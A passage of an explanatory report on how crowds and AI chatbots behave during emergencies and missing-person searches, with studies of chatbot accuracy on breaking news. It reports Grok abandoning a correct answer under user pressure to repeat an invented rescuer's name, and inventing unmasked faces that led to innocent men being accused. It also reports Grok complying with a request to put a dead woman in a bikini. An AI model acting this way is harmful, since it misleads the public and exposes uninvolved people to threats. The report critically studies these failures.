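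### What crowds do well

The most useful members of the public in these cases mostly reported something they had seen themselves. The two dog walkers helped Lancashire police narrow the time of Bulley's disappearance to a 23-minute window. In Calgary, the decisive tip described an object at a particular place, which officers could check. By contrast, the people who named a missing student as a Boston bomber were guessing from blurry pictures.

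Crowds can also search places that police cannot cover alone. Calgary police asked residents to look in their own yards, sheds and garages, and under their decks. Estate agents, who can often get into empty houses, joined in after police asked for help, according to Global News' *Calgary realtors join forces to help search for missing 11-year-old boy* (2026). Police also told people who saw the boy to follow him and call rather than approach him, because strangers might frighten him. A chatbot that encouraged a user to search but left out this instruction could have made things worse.

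Lancashire police gave their volunteers less direction and, in that first weekend, not enough to do. A family friend set up a hub for local searchers but told the College of Policing that it received little support from the police. Residents felt they lacked information, and someone suggested to the reviewers that security camera images of Bulley from that morning would have helped. The College agreed that police could have made more use of local knowledge.

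Missing-child alerts bring in the public on a much larger scale. In North America, an Amber Alert interrupts broadcasts and sends messages to phones, usually after an abduction. When a boy went missing in Calgary, police did not suspect foul play, but people still asked why there had been no alert sooner (Global News, *Search for missing Calgary boy prompts concerns*, 2026). After the boy died, advocates demanded changes to the system (Wood, *Advocates demand Amber Alert changes after tragic end to search*, 2026).

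The effect of such alerts is hard to measure, because a child found after an alert might have been found without one. Timothy Griffin and colleagues studied several hundred American cases in *Does AMBER Alert "Save Lives"?* (2016) and concluded that some alerts helped to recover children, but they found little evidence that alerts routinely save lives. Many of the abductors were parents or other relatives who may never have intended to kill the child. The study shows that a count of recovered children overstates what alerts achieve, but not that alerts are useless. Wider criteria would also mean more alerts, and people who receive too many may start to ignore them.

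Volunteers can also help from a distance. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people around the world traced roads and buildings from satellite images onto OpenStreetMap, a free online map that relief teams then used. Finding one person this way is much harder. In 2007 thousands of volunteers searched satellite images for the plane of the missing American aviator Steve Fossett, without success, and a hiker found some of his belongings a year later. Mapping also carries less risk for private people than identifying a suspect, because a volunteer who draws a road in the wrong place hasn't accused anyone, and another volunteer can correct the mistake from the same image.

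## How reliable are chatbots on events that are hours old?

Chatbots with web search have become much better at answering questions about the day's news. They can still make serious mistakes in the first hours of an emergency, especially when the question contains a rumor.

### A test on same-day news

The most detailed evidence comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected the top articles from six regional BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn each service's articles into 25 questions a day about specific details, such as a number, a place or a quotation, with five possible answers each. All six chatbots could search the web and answered the same 2,100 questions.

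Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 got 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0. These scores are an improvement on 2022, when other researchers started a weekly news quiz for such systems and the best ones scored about 60 percent.

People who ask a chatbot about a shooting don't give it five possible answers, one of them correct. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots the same questions with and without such options, and average accuracy was 87 percent with them and about 71 percent without. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy without the options is probably closer to what users get, and even that may be too high, since the questions were precisely worded and stated the date.

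Two of the published errors concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Asked how many children were among the nine dead, GPT-5 answered five, although the BBC had reported six. Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. It didn't find a reported time, so it estimated one. The lockdown began at 1:20 p.m. and police evacuated the school "more than two hours" later, so it answered 3:30. The councillor had waited until after 5 p.m. The reasoning sounds sensible, which makes the mistake hard for a reader to catch.

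### Most errors began with the search

Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 percent of them, the chatbot failed to find adequate material, and in another 33 percent it found an article on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3 percent came from misreading the correct source. Turning off web search cut accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points.

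Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar result for political and other claims that fact-checkers had rated. Leading models did poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, and giving them well-chosen evidence helped most. To get better answers during an emergency, developers may therefore gain more from improving the list of sources than from waiting for a more capable model.

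Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10 percent, which is closer to the figures in English shipping reports than to the 7 percent in the BBC's Hindi article. Across all the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, and the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which the chatbots handled badly in every language.

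That last point matters for missing people. Many of the Hindi failures involved village incidents and statements by people whom the English-language press had hardly covered. Marta's disappearance is also a story with little press coverage in any language.

The answers gave users little warning of these failures. GPT-5 cited a source in 98 percent of its answers but ranked fifth of the six chatbots in accuracy, and there was no clear link across the group between citing sources and being right. Asking a second chatbot is also a weaker check than it seems, because chatbots from different companies often made the same wrong substitution in Hindi.

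### Why naming a suspect is harder

BBC stories are a favourable test for chatbots because professional reporters write them, search engines index them well, and other outlets repeat the main facts. Although the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and three of the chatbots almost never cited it, they could usually find the same facts elsewhere.

Every ordinary question in the test had an answer that had already been published. After the Brown shooting, the right answer to "Who is the gunman?" from Saturday afternoon until Thursday night was that the authorities had not named anyone. The test gave little credit for that kind of answer. In the version without answer options, graders marked a chatbot wrong for replying that it could not find the information. That is reasonable for a quiz about published articles, but in an unfolding emergency it would reward a chatbot for guessing a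 suspect's name.

The test also treated the BBC article as the truth, so a chatbot that repeated an official mistake from the article would have scored a point. This rarely matters for stories about tariff revenues or a film star's illness, but it would have mattered on the night of the Brown shooting.

A 5 percent error rate on 2,100 unrelated questions also doesn't show how many people would get a wrong answer about a suspect. Errors on unrelated questions are scattered over many subjects, but if thousands of people ask the same chatbot for a gunman's name on the same evening, most of them may get an answer drawn from the same few pages. If those pages name an innocent man, the chatbot could give his name to nearly all of them.

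### The invented rescuer at Bondi Beach

At about 6:40 p.m. on Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, tackled one of the gunmen and took his gun. Video of this reached X about an hour later, and by about 11 p.m. the television network 7News had identified al Ahmed, according to the news site Indicator.

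Meanwhile, a website published an "exclusive interview" with a different rescuer, an invented IT professional, in his hospital bed. The site's name resembled that of The Daily Aus, a real Australian news service. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that someone had registered the site's address on the day of the attack, and that the article put the shooting on Saturday afternoon instead of Sunday evening. Many of the site's links did not work. The supposed reporter's photo changed whenever the page reloaded, according to EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*.

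Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, traced how Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, came to repeat the invented name. Two users had taken offence at a viral post that presented al Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the rescuer's real name, and it correctly named al Ahmed. The other then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok switched to the invented name and repeated the article's claim that the prime minister had visited the man. This happened early on Monday, hours after 7News had identified al Ahmed, so a shortage of facts does not explain the error.

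*How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After the Bondi Beach Attack* (Boufous, 2025) quotes an exchange in which Grok changed a correct answer after even less persuasion. Grok had correctly described al Ahmed and cited ABC News, but a user replied with the false name and accused ABC of pushing an agenda. To support its new answer, Grok cited The Daily Aus, the real service that the fake site imitated, and "corrections on X" by the investor Bill Ackman. But in his post, as quoted in Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025), Ackman said that reports of the invented name were false.

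Grok was also wrong about real photos and videos. It described the video of al Ahmed disarming the gunman as "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree". It identified a photo of him injured as one of an Israeli hostage and said another scene from the attack showed a cyclone, the news agency AFP reported. Some people falsely accused a wounded survivor of faking his injuries and shared a Grok answer that called a genuine photo of him "staged" or "fake". An AI-generated picture also circulated, supposedly showing someone painting blood on the survivor's face.

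The attack even appeared in answers to unrelated questions. According to The Journal, when a user asked "How bad is this?" about the technology company Oracle's attempt to issue bonds, Grok replied with the number of dead and injured at Bondi.

Users corrected many of these errors. Grok withdrew the cyclone claim after someone pressed it to look again. Information Age found that Grok's answers about al Ahmed gradually improved after repeated corrections, although it still sometimes gave the invented name. Silk (2025) reported in *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* that other users attached a public note to the palm-tree answer, which called the answer misleading and confirmed that the video was real.

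That note came from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X write short corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if enough people rate it helpful, including people who have disagreed with one another in the past. Indicator found 358 notes about al Ahmed's identity from 14 to 16 December. On the day of the attack, more than 11 percent of all notes written on X were about him. These figures count notes written, so they don't show how many readers saw a correction. Bondi was also a nearly ideal case for the system, because the attack drew worldwide attention and reputable sources had exposed the hoax within hours.

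The same evening, people mistook an unrelated Sydney man for a suspect with the same name. After the name got out, they searched for it on Facebook, found him, and posted a picture of him in a cricket shirt next to a photo of the suspect, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reported that the American network CBS News also repeated the false claim. A chatbot that relied only on established outlets would have avoided the invented rescuer but might still have identified this man as the suspect.

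It is unclear how much Grok added to the confusion. A commentator in Startup Daily doubted that its false answers spread widely and thought people mostly used it to back up what they already believed.

### How people use Grok on X

Some evidence supports that doubt. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025. Half of Grok's replies got 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply got no likes or reposts. But these figures don't count screenshots, and one user with a large following can spread an answer further, as may have happened with the survivor's photo.

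About 37 percent of the requests were for information, such as who is in a picture, and 18 percent were for Grok to verify something. Four out of five requests were replies in an existing conversation, so people were mostly asking about claims they had just read. More than three quarters of the users in the sample asked only once. The sample starts in the month X integrated Grok, so some of them may just have been trying it out.

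Grok typically answered within three minutes. When a post received a Community Note that readers could see, the note typically became visible 21 hours after the post. In 86 percent of those cases, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared. Grok's answer is therefore often the only check available on X during the first day of an emergency, even if few people read each answer.

Most posts never get a visible Community Note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected nearly 48,000 requests from January and February 2026 asking Grok whether a post was true. Of the posts they could compare with Community Notes, only 3.3 percent carried a visible note. Among posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51 percent true. Community Notes does not publicly display notes that confirm a post, so a reader who wrongly doubted al Ahmed's name could have learned from Grok that it was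 correct, but not from a note on a post that gave it. This is an advantage of chatbots, provided that the answer is right.

Grok's accuracy is hard to measure, partly because experts often disagree. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3 percent. In *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of that study, Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, gave opposite verdicts on about 14 percent of the posts both rated. Grok may also be less accurate on breaking news than these figures suggest, because they cover all kinds of posts. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts in the first days of that war. Indicator says Grok's verdicts may be more right than wrong overall,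 but advises against relying on a single answer about a fast-moving story.

Users also have trouble checking the answers. Wack and Warren found that only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. Someone who asked Grok about a suspect would often be unable to tell whether the name came from the police or from a website that was a few hours old.

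Chatbots may also weaken the system that corrects them. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou estimated that people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Community Notes was also changing for other reasons, so Grok may not account for the whole decline.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

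The alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine, which can also mislead people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared the two. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and another that assumed it had.

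In NPR's test, six chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, for example, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links did worse than both.

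Some chatbot answers repeated the false story but included a warning. Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking. A late warning is even less useful in an emergency, because worried readers may stop reading once they see a name.

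Chatbots did well in NPR's test, but the result is weaker evidence of how they perform in the first hours of an emergency. NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every story in the test, and some of the stories were months old. The stories also concerned governments and armies, which many reporters cover. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers behind the Grok study above, told NPR that in his research AI tools gave false information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Those conditions hold in the first hours after a shooting and, for most private people, at any time.

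Chatbots did worse in NewsGuard's own tests. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each test uses only ten claims, so the choice of claims can change the result a lot. The rate was 20 percent in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35 percent a month later, in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. The monitors are better evidence that the problem persists than that it is growing or shrinking.

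A later NewsGuard audit, published in September 2026, examined the sources that chatbots cite. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers to questions about American elections, and 48 percent of those answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer included a warning that a cited site was partisan. The 48 percent isn't an error rate, because a partisan site can still report accurate facts. But the fake site that invented the Bondi rescuer also posed as local news, and the audit suggests that chatbots still seldom warn users about such sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells labels that rate news sites.

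Models also change faster than researchers can test them. GPT-5 was already out of date when Suzgun and colleagues tested it, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, have since replaced all six in that study. Grok 3, which the fact-checkers judged, is also obsolete. NewsGuard was still testing ChatGPT-5.2 in May 2026. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the causes of the errors may last longer, since a better model still has to find the right page, which may not exist in the first hours after an event.

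### "Why did this man do it?"

Suppose one of Marta's neighbours uploads the nephew's photo and asks a chatbot, "Why did this man do it?" Her question has a false premise, that he did it, and could lead the chatbot to supply a motive. If she had asked who did it, the chatbot could have said that nobody knows.

The search can make this worse, because in a data void most of the results will come from people who already blame him. The chatbot may then report that he shouted at her on Tuesday evening, making an ordinary quarrel look like a motive for murder. Every sentence in the answer could be accurate, so checking the individual facts might not reveal the problem.

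Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle false premises. Over four days they changed one detail in English-language questions about real events and added a sixth option, such as "insufficient information". In one question, they asked who the six survivors of a California avalanche were, but one of the options described the nine people it had killed. A chatbot that matched the wording to the news report would have listed the dead as survivors. The researchers put 100 such questions to each of four chatbots and also checked how often each one detected the false premise, whether or not its final answer was correct.

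| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary English questions | Correct with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than the 17 percent it would have scored by guessing. One question wrongly stated that Jesse Jackson Jr., a former American congressman, had died, and asked for his birth name. It was his father who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive.

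Grok gave the most correct answers. It detected far fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude, but its searches often led it to the right facts anyway. Claude usually detected that something was wrong but then often chose a wrong option. Grok's approach is better for a quiz, but detecting the false premise matters more for the question about Marta's nephew. A chatbot that replies "police have not said that anyone harmed her" has given the neighbour the most important fact, even if it can add nothing else.

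The researchers asked each chatbot only 100 questions and designed them to mislead, so these results don't show how often ordinary users get such answers. NPR's monastery question suggests that newer chatbots can handle some false premises well. But in both tests, reliable reports contradicted the premise. No newspaper will have reported that Marta's nephew did nothing on Tuesday night, so to answer well, a chatbot has to notice that no reliable source has accused him. That is harder than finding an article that says the claim is false.

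A chatbot can't solve this by rejecting every such question. If police charge the nephew on Friday, a neighbour who asks why he did it may only want to know what the prosecutors allege. The chatbot could report the charge and the alleged motive, and say that no court has convicted him. On Wednesday, when only his neighbours suspected him, the chatbot would have had to invent a motive to answer the same question.

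## What happens when a model draws or alters a person in the news?

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Videos of the shooting spread within hours. A mask covered the lower half of the agent's face and officials did not name him, so people asked Grok to show them what he looked like.

### A masked agent in Minneapolis

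Users on X uploaded stills from the videos and told Grok to take off the mask. Tuquero's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (2026) reported that Grok filled in the hidden part of the face. Several versions circulated. In one, the unmasked man pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other, while in others he smiled or had both hands on the phone. A Facebook post asked for help identifying him and told readers to call the Minneapolis police. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reported that one post on X got more than a million views.

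By late that evening, people were sharing a name along with the face, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. The name belonged to at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. On Thursday he found his Facebook pages full of accusations. He and his family received threats, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other man was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main local newspaper. After one post proposed finding his address, thousands of hostile posts followed, according to Hillis (2026) in *False Identification of ICE Shooter*. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found a post that gave a phone number and urged people to demand his prosecution.

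Nobody has established how the name became attached to the face. Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, told the publisher that people had probably put the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the name. The gun shop owner looks like the man in the fake pictures, which fits that explanation. Gizmodo also thought people were using facial recognition, but suggested the name might have come from the publisher.

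Reporters instead identified the agent through court records. Hours after the shooting, the homeland security secretary said that a vehicle had dragged the same officer in an earlier incident. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NPR matched her description to a criminal case about an arrest in a Minneapolis suburb the previous June, and that her department confirmed the match. The court records named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross. A law enforcement source also confirmed the name to the Minnesota Star Tribune (*Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis*, 2026).

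The department would not confirm the name and told the newspaper to delete its story, saying agents faced a surge of death threats. The newspaper replied, in effect, that the man it had named was a government employee at the centre of a major investigation. People can reasonably disagree about whether to publish even a correct name. But readers could check the reporters' main steps against public records, which they could not do for the invented face.

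People online also made mistakes without AI. Goldin (2026), in *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, found real photos of two other women passed off as pictures of Good. One had won an honourable mention in the same student poetry contest as Good, and the other was a former wrestling personality who shared her first name. So some people would probably have accused the wrong man even if Grok had refused, but Grok generated a complete face, which made the accusation look like the result of an investigation.

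### Why a model cannot see behind a mask

Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldin that neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct a face when half of it is hidden. A more capable model would not help, because the image lacks the necessary information. The pixels in the masked area show the cloth, and they would look the same whether the man underneath had thin lips, a moustache or a scar on his chin.

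Many different faces therefore fit the visible pixels equally well. A model generates one of them based on what it learned from other people's faces. It may get the skin tone right, because some skin shows above the mask, and it may produce a plausible jaw from the width of the forehead. But many other jaws would be just as plausible, so the one it produces may not match the man's.

*DiverseFlow* (2025), which presents a method for getting more varied results from image generators, uses this ambiguity as a test. The test hides about half of a face, mainly the nose and mouth, and has a model complete it four times. The covered area is large because hiding only a cheek would leave little room for the results to differ. An X user who receives one unmasked face from Grok doesn't see the other faces it could have produced. Seeing four different men under the same cap would at least make it obvious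 that each face was a guess.

More information about the person can help. Another frame of the video may show the real chin if the mask slips, but the agent in Minneapolis kept his face covered throughout. *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training a model to stay closer to the right face by comparing its output with the target person's identity. That works in training because the researchers know who the person is, but investigators who already had a clear photo of the agent would not need a model to draw him.

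### Sharpening, filling in and generating

Removing a mask is an example of filling in, where the original image contains no information about the area the user wants to see. Sharpening starts from a blurry face, which does contain some information. That information rules out a great many faces, but many others would also match the image, as with the man in the doorbell still from Marta's street.

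*PULSE* (2020), an early system for sharpening faces, shows how weakly a blurry picture constrains the result. It searches the faces that an image generator can make for one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk, rather than adding detail to the picture itself. The match can be somebody else's face. Soon after PULSE was released, people gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama and it returned a white man's face.

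The evidence on whether sharpening helps to identify people is mixed. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) tested AI restoration under conditions like those of police work and found that applying the tools indiscriminately made facial recognition worse, sometimes catastrophically. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) gives examples where enhancement helped. In one, software matched a poor camera image to the wrong person before enhancement and to the right person afterwards. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) also reports a benefit.

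These results can all be true because the successes involved uncovered faces and people the researchers could already identify, so they could check whether the software had improved a match. Someone using Grok on a stranger's face cannot tell a correction from a new mistake. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a restoration method, warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a restored face can mislead people who use it to recognise someone.

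A user can also ask for an entirely new image, such as "the gunman being arrested", which contains no pixels from the event. In practice, chatbots don't clearly separate this from sharpening a photo. When someone asks for a clearer face, the tool redraws the whole frame, including parts that were already clear, so "enhanced" photos often contain new clothes or objects. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in Utah in September 2025, X users asked Grok to improve the FBI's photos of a person of interest. One further request for better quality made him look like Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims*.

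Older tools can make a picture easier to see without this risk. Cropping or brightening a photo changes how the recorded pixels appear but doesn't invent facial features.

### Forty wrong people

Putting a name to a face usually takes a second step, a search through a database of other faces, which produces false matches even when the photo is genuine. Suppose a search tool compares a real photo with the faces of 400,000 people and wrongly reports a match for one in every 10,000. It will return about 40 wrong people. If the right man isn't in the database, every result is wrong. If he is and the tool finds him, he is one of about 41 results, and a user who picks one at random has about a 2.4 percent chance of being right.

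The error rate in this example is invented, and good systems do much better with good photographs. But the number of wrong matches grows with the size of the database. To expect fewer than one wrong match among 400,000 people, the tool would need an error rate below one in 400,000. Among 40 million people, the rate would have to be below one in 40 million. Some tools also always return the closest faces in the database, even when the resemblance is poor.

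Investigators can still use a list of 40 people if the photograph is genuine. They can check who was in the city that morning, who owns such a jacket and who has an alibi, and they may be left with the right man.

Searching with an invented face returns a list of people who resemble someone who doesn't exist, so the real agent would appear on it only by luck. Narrowing the list makes matters worse, because it leaves the innocent person who best fits the story. The gun shop owner in Missouri had served 23 years in the Army National Guard, which could have looked like confirmation to someone who already believed the picture.

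### When an invented detail changes the story

An AI-altered picture can also help the actual suspect. After police arrested a man for the Kirk shooting, people compared his mugshot with an altered picture, noticed that the ears and mouth were different, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man, according to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025). The picture could have done more damage before the arrest by discouraging tips, and police logs wouldn't show the calls people didn't make. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* that people might hesitate to call the police if the person they suspected didn't match the popular fake.

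The same thing happened in February 2026, a month after the Minneapolis case. An 84-year-old woman had disappeared from her home in Arizona, and the FBI released footage of a masked figure at her door. An X user had Grok remove the mask and posted the face with the comment "Better than nothing", according to Gizmodo's *World's Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026). A neighbour who saw only the masked figure might have considered everyone she knew with that build and walk, but the invented face could lead her to rule out the right person. Grok also followed another user's request to put a keffiyeh, a scarf often associated with Palestinians, on the figure's head. Users could alter evidence in this way to fit a culprit they already had in mind.

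Invented objects can matter as much as invented faces. Later in January, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Officials said he had approached the officers with a handgun. Verified videos showed him holding a phone, and an agent taking a gun from Pretti's holster. Briceño (2026) reported in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that an AI-altered frame, in which one officer had no head, made the object in Pretti's hand look like a gun.

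A US senator who wanted to condemn the killing displayed the altered frame on the Senate floor. His office later said that staff had not realised it had been edited, according to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). Others were using the same image to claim that Pretti had been armed when the officers seized him. Since the senator's staff overlooked a missing head, it would be unwise to rely on ordinary viewers to notice smaller errors, such as a misplaced phone.

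### Police who published altered pictures

People tend to trust a picture more when it comes from the police, but the police use the same tools as everyone else. During the search for Kirk's killer, a sheriff's office in Utah posted one of the Grok pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect". Grok had added a watch that wasn't in the FBI's photos. More than 1,000 people shared the post. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced but declined to take it down, saying that government agencies should not delete posts. Bueermann thought the office was probably obliged to remove the picture, because it directed people toward someone other than the suspect.

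In other cases the police only wanted a tidier picture. An officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photo of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The department said in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Maine agency apologizes for using AI to edit evidence photo* that the tool also altered the packaging, and that nobody there noticed before posting the photo.

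News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reports that in September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, tried to improve a blurry photo of a recovered bass guitar with AI. The edit put the logo of a much cheaper brand on the guitar, and commenters accused the police of exaggerating its value. The mistake was a minor embarrassment, but the same kind of error on a suspect's jacket could send searchers after the wrong person.

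Police in Vancouver used software to remove the names of accused people from a photo of seized drugs and cash, and the post carried a "made with AI" label. After complaints, they replaced the picture with the original, cropped to leave out the names, according to CTV News' *Vancouver police explain “made with AI” image of seized drugs, cash*. Cropping was simpler and protected the accused equally well, without casting doubt on the rest of the evidence.

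A chatbot that gives extra weight to pictures from official accounts would have accepted the sheriff's fake. It would have done better to compare the picture with the photos the FBI had released, since the sheriff's office had no photo of its own.

### Portraits of the dead

False pictures of people in the news can appear in tributes as well as accusations. On 22 August 2026, a car travelling the wrong way on a main road near Middlesbrough, in northeast England, hit a police vehicle and killed two Cleveland Police officers. Tributes on social media soon included portraits of two men in uniform who were not the officers. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that the force confirmed the portraits were AI-generated, that they did not match the genuine photos it had released, and that the image containing them had an invisible watermark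 from OpenAI's tools.

The people who shared the tributes may have meant well. But a model given only a name and a job has no information about what an officer looked like, so it draws a stranger in uniform. The officers' families and friends then see that stranger mourned under the officer's name. The real photo would have made a better tribute, and users who didn't have it could have written a tribute without a portrait.

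An AI image based on a real photo can still mislead. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the American channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of Pretti it had found online without realising that someone had used AI to alter his appearance. His shoulders looked broader, and critics accused the channel of making him more handsome. AAP's *NZ 'media outlet' misrepresents news with AI images and video* found that a Facebook page in New Zealand had animated a police-released photo of a 15-year-old girl killed in a landslide, so that she appeared to perform acrobatic dance moves.

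Other alterations are cruel even if they fool nobody. Gizmodo reported that an X user gave Grok a picture of Good's body in her car and asked it to put her in a bikini, and Grok complied. Labeling the picture as AI-generated would not have helped her family.

### Sketches, posters and satire

People had good reasons to draw missing people and suspects long before image models existed. In age progression, forensic artists use old photos of a child who has been missing for years, and often photos of relatives, to estimate what the child looks like now. The artist is guessing, as Grok was in Minneapolis, but starts from a known person's face. The poster normally includes the estimated age and a real photo. A poor likeness makes the child harder to recognise, but it doesn't implicate anyone in a crime. In the first hours of a search, a recent photo is more useful.

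A police sketch is closer to the Minneapolis pictures because it shows an unidentified suspect, and it can also be a poor likeness, but Bueermann rejected the comparison. The main difference is that a sketch relies on the memory of a witness who saw the face, while nobody who had seen the agent's mouth described it to Grok. If a witness described a suspect to a model, the picture would have the same basis as a sketch. It should still look like a sketch, because viewers can tell from pencil lines that the face is approximate, and a photorealistic version would hide this. A chatbot cannot check whether a user who claims to be a witness saw anything, so the police are better placed to commission such a picture.

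News organisations use drawings too, for example to show a courtroom where cameras are not allowed. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, requires a specific purpose and a senior editor's explicit permission for any use of generative AI, and a person must check the result. Some Facebook pages that now cover crime are less careful. In April 2026, one posted a realistic but fake image of body bags at the scene of a triple killing in the New Zealand city of Hastings. The image's creator later said he was reviewing his use of AI (Gower, 2026, *Police, Netsafe warn about AI photo of body bags at triple-homicide scene*).

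Satire works only when the audience recognizes the exaggeration. People recognize it more easily when the target is a politician, whose face and record they already know. If someone posted a joke picture of Marta's nephew in handcuffs, most viewers would know nothing about him except the rumor, and many would take the picture as news of his arrest.

A picture is fabricated evidence if it looks like a record of the event and shows something that nobody observed. A cartoon usually does not qualify because it does not look like a record, and a brightened photograph does not qualify because it adds nothing to the scene. The images of the unmasked agent and of the body bags in Hastings met both conditions. AI can be used to make or edit a picture without fabricating evidence, but a picture made for an honest purpose can still be fabricated evidence, as the senator's office discovered.

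The picture of Marta in her green coat crosses this line if viewers could mistake it for a real sighting. A safer poster would show the unaltered police photograph beside a simple drawing of a green coat with the words "wearing a coat like this".

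## What rules do developers and platforms already have?

The volunteer who wants a realistic picture of Marta in her green coat may break OpenAI's rules. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and Marta cannot consent because she is missing. A poster with a plain drawing of a coat would be fine, because nobody could mistake the drawing for a photograph of her. The rule gives a sensible result here, although it doesn't mention emergencies.

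### What the five companies forbid

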